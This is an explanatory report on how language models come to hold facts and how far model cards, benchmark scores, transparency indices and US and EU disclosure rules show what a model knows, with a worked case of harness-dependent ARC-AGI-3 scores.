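# Model cards and benchmark scores as evidence of what a language model knows

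## Language models, benchmarks and model cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its purpose, training, test results and limits. For a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of the card consists of test results, mostly scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Buyers, journalists and regulators treat the scores as evidence of what a model can do, and often of what it knows. Whether the scores are good evidence of knowledge depends partly on how a model acquires facts.

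### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model predicts text by taking a passage split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are often billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, software runs through an enormous body of text and computes a penalty at each token, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. In "Vienna is the capital of Austria", the penalty for "Austria" is 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if the probability was 90%. *PretrainRL* (2026) explains that this objective by itself forces a model to absorb a great deal of factual knowledge, because facts make text easier to predict. Developers don't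 enter these facts individually, and training doesn't produce a list of them.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of invented people, written from sentence templates. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which words can fill the birthplace slot. Its performance then stalled at the best level possible with those statistics and no information about individuals, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people. Finally, the model began to link names to attributes. The test sentences used wordings that the model had never seen for the person in question, so memorizing sentences would not have been enough.

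Earlier research, which Zucchet and colleagues summarize, gives a rough picture of how a model completes "James Frida Zhu is a native of". A model processes text in layers with two main components: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. Attention in the early layers gathers the parts of the name at its last token. The feed-forward layers then work somewhat like a lookup table, with the name as the key and the man's attributes as the entries. Attention in later layers picks out the attribute that fits the sentence, which raises the probability of "Shanghai". But *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) cautions that finding where a fact is stored in the weights does not explain how an ordinary question leads the model to it.

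Models do not hold all facts equally well. For Pythia-12B, a model with public training text, *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the number of times a subject appears in that text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and model size into one formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked whether the references were real, and fitted

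quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how much training text covers it), and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The Greek letters inside the brackets are constants that the team estimated from the data. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the two quantities accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. That leaves a good deal unexplained, and references are an unusual kind of fact, but the direction fits the Pythia result: a big model does better than a small one, and both do worse on obscure topics.

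Missing facts are hard to spot from a model's output, because a model that lacks a fact usually answers anyway. In the biography experiment, the model began making overconfident predictions about people absent from the training text as soon as it started to learn facts about the people in it.

All of this concerns parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its trained weights alone. Many products add a search tool that fetches web pages or documents and places their text in the model's input. The model can then give the right birthplace for someone who never appeared in its training text, or a wrong one because the search returned a bad page. A score that a model earns with search therefore describes the model and the search tool together. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls answering without outside help "closed-book question answering", by analogy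 with an exam. Recalling facts and using supplied text are separate enough abilities that researchers can try to suppress the first and keep the second. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) masked names in the training text to keep facts about particular people and things out of the weights, then tested the models both closed-book and with the relevant text supplied.

### From one answer to a percentage

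A benchmark question could be "Where was James Frida Zhu born?", with the reference answer "Shanghai", which the model does not see. A model gets 1 point for answering "Shanghai" and 0 for "Cairo". The scoring rule has to specify in advance whether "China" counts as correct. The benchmark score is the total number of points divided by the number of questions. A model that gets 620 out of 1,000 questions right scores 62%, and that figure goes into the model card.

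Some tests give partial credit. Smith and colleagues compared each reference with library databases field by field, weighting the title and identifier at 0.25 each, the authors at 0.20, and the year and venue at 0.15 each. A matching field adds its weight to the score and a contradicted field subtracts it. A reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year, and no identifier gets 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.45. The missing identifier is left out of the possible total, so the final score is 0.45 out of 0.75, or 0.60. The team then combined the scores for all the references on a topic into one figure for each model. Because the models chose which references to list, well-known works may be overrepresented, and the figure may overstate a model's knowledge of the topic as a whole.

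A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Vienna, capital of, Austria). A knowledge base is a structured, searchable collection of triples. A user can ask for everything with the relation "capital of" and get back every capital on file. The comparison between language models and knowledge bases goes back to a 2019 paper, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) credits with the first systematic look at the relational facts in language models. The comparison is only an analogy, because a knowledge base returns the same fact however the user asks for it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a language model that has learned to use a fact in one task often fails to produce it in another.

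Precision is the share of a model's statements that are correct. If a model makes ten statements about Vienna and eight are true, its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of a reference set of facts that the model states. If the reference set has 40 facts about Vienna and the eight true statements cover eight of them, recall is 20%, so the same output can be mostly accurate and still omit most of the reference facts.

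Checking statements by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's statements. A judge might receive the statement "Vienna lies on the Danube" along with an encyclopedia passage and return "supported". OpenAI was already doing something similar in 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes using GPT-4 to detect made-up content in answers that were supposed to draw only on a given text.

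### Model cards began with small classifiers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written for a conference in January 2019, proposed the model card when machine learning had no standard way of documenting a finished model. The card was meant to be one or two pages long, with nine sections.

| Section | What the developer puts there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, license, contact |
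| Intended use | The uses and users the developer planned for, and uses out of scope |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data |
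| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

The most important part of the proposal was the seventh section, where Mitchell and colleagues wanted results split by group and by condition because an overall score can hide a failure that affects a few people. They started from commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that such systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that their errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned women. Users discovered the problem after release, though a table in the documentation could have shown it beforehand. Splitting results by one characteristic at a time may still miss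 such a problem. The paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women, even though the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs.

Conditions matter for the same reason. A face detector may do worse in low light or with a different camera, and a buyer who plans to use it in a dim corridor needs its low-light score more than its average score.

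One of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that classifies photographs as smiling or not smiling. The results, broken down by age and sex, show that its "smiling" classifications were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other card covers a filter for toxic comments. The first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did better. The paper cites this difference as a reason to issue a new card with every release. It also says that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of its creators, and that standardization is unlikely to prevent misleading results soon.

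Both examples are classifiers with a narrow task. The smile detector has two possible outputs, every test photograph has a correct label, and four error rates cover every way an output can be wrong. A page of test results therefore describes almost all of such a model's behavior.

### One form for models with many uses

Developers of language models adopted model cards almost at once. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it published a model card based on the Mitchell proposal. GPT-2 continues any text a user gives it, so the card had no single use to describe. On factual matters, OpenAI mostly set a limit. It wrote that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and that it did not support uses that needed true output. Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of models, repeats that passage in its supplementary *GPT-2* card. For the smallest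 GPT-2, this second card lists ten test results, including 45.99% accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. None of the ten results comes from a test of factual questions.

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes the problems with using the original model card format for a general-purpose model. Even the basic entries are hard to write, because the model can take in and produce almost any text. Developers tend to list broad uses such as "summarization", or give sample prompts and answers, which can mislead if the developer picks the best ones. Evaluation is also difficult, because a company that builds a search assistant may adapt the model and connect it to other software, and the original score may not describe what its customers use.

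It also became less obvious how to break results down by group, because questions about the Congress of Vienna can't be sorted by age and sex as photographs of people can. Google's outline *Explore a model card* lists a model summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation, but doesn't mention results by group, even though most of the Mitchell paper's authors worked at Google. For factual knowledge, the natural counterpart would be a breakdown by subject and by how much people have written about it, since Smith and colleagues found large differences there.

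Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued for system cards on the grounds that a card for one model cannot explain a product that runs on several. The same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. Meta's pilot card covered Instagram's feed ranking. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes a system card that opens with a diagram of the components, links to each one's model card, and follows a sample input through the whole system.

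OpenAI kept the term "system card" but shifted the emphasis to safety. The system card appended to its technical report on GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) credits both earlier forms. It describes what more than 50 outside experts found when they tested the model for risks, and what the company did in response through training, usage rules and monitoring. Anthropic now publishes system cards of this kind too, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), while Google has mostly stayed with the term "model card". Developers currently vary a great deal in what they include in either document.

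The GPT-4 card does report that the release version scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model on internal tests of avoiding false claims about the world. That is a large improvement, but the score doesn't show which false claims had gone and which remained. Equal scores also don't show whether two models answered the same questions correctly. If each gets 620 of the same 1,000 questions right, they may have as few as 240 correct answers in common. Liao and Vaughan observed in 2023 that no technique gave a complete picture of a model's knowledge. How much a card's test scores reveal about which facts a model holds remains an open question.

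## What model cards report and what the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card for a new flagship model in the first days of September 2026. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long. In both documents, the section on factual errors takes up about a page. Most of the rest is about what the model can do, how people might misuse it and whether it behaves as its developer intends.

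### Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model that the company offers in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it. In November, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, with its own card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between that card's section on training and those in earlier cards.

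The chapter on capabilities lists 35 benchmarks, counting the three versions of the coding test SWE-bench separately and repeated uses of the same test once. Most test how well a model does work such as fixing software, operating a computer, reading charts or designing proteins. GMMLU and MILU are the only two that come close to testing general knowledge without search. Both consist of multiple-choice, exam-style questions in many languages, so a model can pick the right answer without being able to produce it unprompted. Anthropic lists both under multilingual performance. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, appears under "agentic search", a heading for tasks in which the model looks things up.

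The card's main evidence on factual recall is in a different chapter, on alignment, under "Factual hallucinations". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. According to Anthropic's summary, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer closed-book questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy is higher than that of every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which scores slightly higher by a margin too small to be meaningful.

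A model's net score can stay almost the same even when it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. In an invented example, a test adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A model that gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 30 unanswered, has a net score of 30. If its successor gets 56 right and 27 wrong, the net score is 29, although the successor gave six more correct answers and seven more false ones. A customer who checks every answer may prefer the successor, while one who publishes answers unchecked would probably want the first model.

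The same card also uses "hallucination" in another sense. Anthropic had other AI models question Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated investigations and concluded that the model "hallucinates less than previously released models". The large improvement was in what the card calls input hallucination, which means misreporting the contents of a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. A reader who saw only the quoted conclusion might expect Mythos 5.1 to make fewer false statements about the world, but it made more of them than Mythos 5 did in the closed-book test.

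The factual score in the summary is for Mythos 5.1, and safeguards make it harder to apply to the public product, Fable 5.1. When a safeguard blocks a request, Fable may pass the conversation to a less capable model. In Anthropic's test, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. A Fable customer who asks about a virus could therefore get an answer from another model, which holds different facts.

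The card's closest statement about which subjects the model knows well or badly is a sentence in the introduction, "Output quality varies by language." The summary names fields in which Mythos 5.1 did well, including bioinformatics and organic chemistry, but these are results on tasks. A model can be good at planning a chemical synthesis and still be wrong about who first carried it out. The card also gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which is approximately when the training text ends. A reader can infer from this that the model can't know about an event in August without search. The cutoff is less informative about an event in May, because people may not have written much about it before the training text ended.

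### OpenAI's cards for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one test under the heading "Hallucinations", called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the later model GPT-6.1 Terra, lists the same single test.

Cases flagged by users have an advantage over exam questions because they come from things people wanted to know, but they are a poor sample of a model's knowledge. People flag an answer when they notice an error, which is easier on a familiar subject. False statements about an obscure composer or a small town are likely to go unnoticed, and models do worst on such subjects. Flagged cases are also harder on average than the questions in ordinary use, so the error rate on them can't be taken as the overall error rate. They are better suited to comparing two models on the same known problem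 areas.

The two September cards have a similar emphasis:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Training data | A paragraph naming broad kinds of source | A section of about a page |
| Factual errors | About a page on factual hallucinations | About a page, with one test on cases flagged by users |
| Safety tests | Weapons, cyberattacks, misuse, mental health, political bias, alignment | Harmful requests, attempts to get around safeguards, mental health, alignment, ease of monitoring |
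| Outside testers | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among others | The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |

The outside testers worked on safety. METR's findings bear on whether Anthropic's model could speed up AI research. The UK institute and Apollo examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment. The institute also studied how easily people can monitor the model for misbehavior, a topic that takes up 28 pages of OpenAI's card. Neither card's table of contents has a heading for an outside check of factual accuracy. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself.

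The word "capabilities" has a narrower meaning in OpenAI's system cards than a buyer might expect. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, "Capabilities on Tracked Categories" refers to three areas of severe risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI puts the scores it uses to promote a model on the launch page. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists results from three tests, none of which measures recall: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

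Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that a lot of what is in a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong. That helps explain how the pages are allocated. A system card is partly a record that the company looked for dangers before release, and minor factual errors, such as getting a composer's birthplace wrong, are not among those dangers.

Cards can also change after publication. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to explain how it had built some of the tests, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anyone who cites a card should therefore note which version they used.

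### Google's cards and open-weight models

Google publishes shorter cards, which it describes as "simple, structured overviews". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than 50, covering music, video and robotics models as well as language models. The Gemini 4 Argon card, the first for the Gemini 4 generation, was updated on October 13, 2026.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), model cards are meant to provide essential information, "including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". A developer could describe subjects the model is weak in under "known limitations", but the heading doesn't require this. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company announced that it was including more information than before about the model's training dataset, distribution and intended uses. It said the change would help developers who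 build on the model.

Google also releases open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Hugging Face page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* gives the license, the kinds of input the model accepts and commands for running it. Readers who have the weights can run the model on any set of questions, which a system card alone doesn't let them do. They can run it with no search tool attached and no safeguard passing the question to a different model. An outsider testing a model through a commercial service can't easily rule out either one.

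### Training data and model size

A detailed description of the training text would be the best substitute for a description of the model's knowledge. The formula from Smith and colleagues suggests that a reader who knew a model's size and how much of its training text covered each topic could at least guess where the model is weak.

Developers of the leading closed models disclose little about how the models were built or what they were trained on. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about Claude Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic says the training data for Fable 5.1 includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. It also says it removed duplicates and filtered the material. It doesn't give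 proportions in this passage, so the reader can't tell whether medicine made up a tenth of the text or a thousandth.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, is about as general. It describes the data for GPT-5.2 as public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. OpenAI wrote that its other models were trained on the same kinds of data, so the description can't explain how GPT-5.2's knowledge differs from theirs.

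### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that other products run on. The researchers score each company out of 100, using 100 indicators, each describing what a company would have to disclose to satisfy it. They look at all public information about a company's main model, including its model card, and at reports that some companies prepare for the index.

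The 2025 edition scored 13 companies. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36. The overall average was much lower than the year before:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
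| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

The changes in the table partly reflect how the researchers collected information, what they measured and which companies they scored, not only companies becoming more open and then less so. In 2023 the researchers gathered what was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025 they rewrote many of the indicators, adding requirements to disclose how companies acquire data and how people use the models. They also scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

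Companies in both editions also lost points, so new companies can't account for the whole fall. Mistral dropped by 37, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Tougher indicators may explain some of that, but Wan and colleagues also found direct reversals in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score in 2025 was far higher than in 2023.

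The scores partly measure how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, and the researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Companies that prepared reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher. A low score may therefore mean that a company keeps information secret, or that it did not spend several weeks filling in the form.

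Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score either. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both released open models, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Outsiders can test those models freely but know little about the text they were trained on.

The index found plenty of benchmark scores but much less information about how companies had obtained them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic provided more information about this overlap than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it reviewed. It also noted that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on internal test software,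 large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Both findings can be right, since the Simula review covers a newer card and compares companies with one another, while the index applies a fixed standard.

Of the 2025 indicators, the two most relevant to factual knowledge cover the composition of the training data by language and by domain. A company that satisfied both would show readers roughly which languages and domains its model was trained on heavily and which lightly. Readers still could not tell which facts the model had learned, because training turns only some of the data into usable knowledge.

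### Why developers disclose little

Developers have several reasons to withhold information about their models, and some are good. When OpenAI withheld the size, data and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety. Data selection is one of the main ways a developer can make its model better than its rivals', so a detailed account of it would help those rivals.

Disclosure also carries legal risk, because a complete list of sources could serve as evidence in future lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies over the use of copyrighted work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. The safety argument applies particularly to knowledge, because an attacker could use a precise account of what a model knows about dangerous pathogens to work out which questions are worth asking.

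Another reason, apart from secrecy, is that training doesn't produce a list of the facts a model has learned. A company that wanted to publish one would first have to compile it by questioning its own model, which would be a research project in itself.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. But its situation differs from OpenAI's because it sells mainly to other businesses. All four companies in the index with that focus were more transparent than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because corporate buyers ask for more documentation. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one, and they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest. If they are right, improvement on those topics would have to come from regulation.

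### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, form of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law allows developers to include this information in a system card or model card.

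Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law therefore requires some capability results, such as those from tests of whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. It doesn't require general benchmark scores or a description of what the model knows. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety if they explain the redactions.

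From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers from 2028. These duties don't include documenting a model's factual knowledge, and capability tests matter under these laws mainly as evidence about severe risks.

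These priorities match those in the cards. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law and the European rules, and some of the outside testing reported in the Fable 5.1 card took place under that framework. A law about catastrophes does not cover a false date in an answer about Austrian history, and there is a reasonable case for regulating catastrophes first.

### The European Union's documentation rules

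The EU AI Act takes a broader approach. The first edition of the transparency index influenced the act's requirements for general-purpose models. Those requirements have applied since August 2, 2025. Article 53 requires three kinds of documentation, each for a different reader.

Regulators can request the technical documentation, which must describe the model's training and testing and include the results of its evaluation, so capability results are compulsory here, though not public. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the computation used in training, and the origin and main characteristics of the data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe their evaluation methods, including how they identify a model's limitations. A regulator would learn the model's size and something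 about its training data, which the published cards for Claude and GPT leave out or describe in general terms, but the list doesn't require an account of the facts the model holds.

The public gets a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, the summary should give the approximate amount of each type of data, the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and information on licensed, user-provided and synthetic data. It contains no test results, though if it shows that a model was trained on a lot of text from medical websites, a reader might reasonably expect that model to know more medicine than one trained on little such text. The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights.

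The third kind of documentation goes to companies that build products on the model. The act requires it to give them a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring information about what a model knows, since a company making a legal research tool would surely count ignorance of Austrian case law as a limitation. But the annex with the minimum contents covers intended tasks, technical requirements, input formats, licensing and training data, and has no entry for test results or for strong and weak subjects.

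Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. The code's Model Documentation Form sets out the documentation duties as fields and marks who is entitled to see each one. The fields cover the model's identity and properties, distribution, uses, training process, data, computation and energy. The form has no field for the subjects the model knows well or badly, and no group of fields for benchmark results. A developer that signs the code agrees to keep the completed form up to date but doesn't have to publish it.

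The act exempts many open-weight developers from providing documentation to regulators and product builders. The exemption applies if the model has a free and open-source license, its weights and basic technical details are public, and it does not pose systemic risk. These developers must still publish the summary of training content. A company that builds on a small open model may therefore receive no official statement of the model's limitations and have to find them through its own testing.

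## What a reader needs to check a reported score

A benchmark score is a claim that a particular model, set up in a particular way, got a particular result on a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". This leaves out which test was used, because MATH is a family of mathematics tests. The figure comes from a company called Artificial Analysis and is for accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a test in that family. If GPT-5 scored 0.96 on a different MATH test, that wouldn't show the claim was false.

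### What should come with a score

A reader who wants to repeat a test, or to work out why two results differ, needs at least the following:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | "GPT-4" can mean any of several releases |
| Benchmark version and subset | Some parts of a test are easier than others, or have been public for longer |
| Prompt | Instructions and worked examples can change the answers |
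| Sampling settings | They control how random the answers are and how long they can get |
| Tools | With search or a calculator, the score describes the model and the tool together |
| Scoring rule | A strict rule rejects answers that a looser one accepts |
| Number of runs | The score may come from one run, an average or the best of several |
| Statistical error | A small lead over another model may be chance |
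| Who ran the test | A developer has an interest in a high score |

The main sampling setting is temperature, usually written T. The software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Before the draw, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Vienna" 80% and "Graz" 20%. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 "Vienna" rises to 94%, and at T = 2 it falls to 67%. Because the draw is random, the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Another setting limits the length of the output. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it gives an answer, and then it usually gets no credit.

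Reuel and colleagues reproduce the full record of one result. The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 84.34%. The record lists the tester, the copy of the dataset, the test software and its version, the scoring rule and the date, which is more than most model cards give. It leaves the sampling settings blank and gives no margin of error for the score.

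A reader can estimate the margin. A score of 84.34% on 198 questions means 167 right answers. If the questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that someone could have written, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.843 × 0.157 / 198) ≈ 0.026

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 79% to 89%. A model that scored 81% on the same test might well be just as good. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 62% has a narrower interval, from 59% to 65%. The formula covers only the luck of which questions are in the test. It doesn't cover the effect of a different prompt or different software, which can be much larger.

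### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, so its scores are weak evidence of factual knowledge, but it shows unusually clearly how much the setup can matter. The model plays unfamiliar games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time, and 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

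*Results*, a list from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra got this score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

The difference is in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two versions in connection with the previous model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks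 before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made a big difference on the Standard harness and little on the other. Oddly, the model did worse with low effort than with none. OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% figure.

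OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the official harness lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

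OpenAI argued that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. A customer who will use the model in ChatGPT should care more about the score with OpenAI's settings, while a researcher comparing models from several companies needs the score without them. ARC Prize now reports both.

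The choice of test setup can change which model ranks first. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal. In ARC Prize's list of results, which has one score per model, GPT-6.2 leads Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%. The same list has OpenAI's models rising from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, but only the July score came from the official harness. The comparable September score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

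A reader also needs to know which games the results in the first table come from and how they were scored. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, which is why OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% even though ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games.

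*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported a score of 98.98% in July, when the best verified score was 7.78%. The team used their own harness and the public games. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8, then used a stronger model, Fable 5, to rerun every game on which Opus scored below 80. They kept the higher score for each game, which can only raise the total. The team disclosed this rule and said that ARC Prize hadn't verified the result. Without knowing the rule, a reader couldn't tell that 98.98% combines scores from two models.

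Published scores, like system cards, can change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its metrics after launching GPT-6 Astra.

### How the Evaluation Cards study worked

ARC Prize published enough for readers to understand the gap between its two scores. In a study published in June 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined how often readers have enough information to understand such a gap. They looked at the records of individual results, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on what they disclose.

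To decide what information should accompany a score, the team reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation and interviewed 12 people who run tests or use the results, including engineers and policy staff. They then collected results that were already public. Some came from converters that read the output of common testing software, some from leaderboards that the team's programs copied, and some from contributors. By June 4, 2026, the collection had 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. English-language tests and the largest models are overrepresented.

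Sources use different names for the same model, metric or benchmark, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so the team wrote software to match them. They checked a sample of 200 names of each kind by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some of the study's comparisons may be between scores on different benchmarks.

Each score gets a path with five levels, which replaces the usual bare combination of model, benchmark and number:

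| Level | What it identifies | GPT-5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

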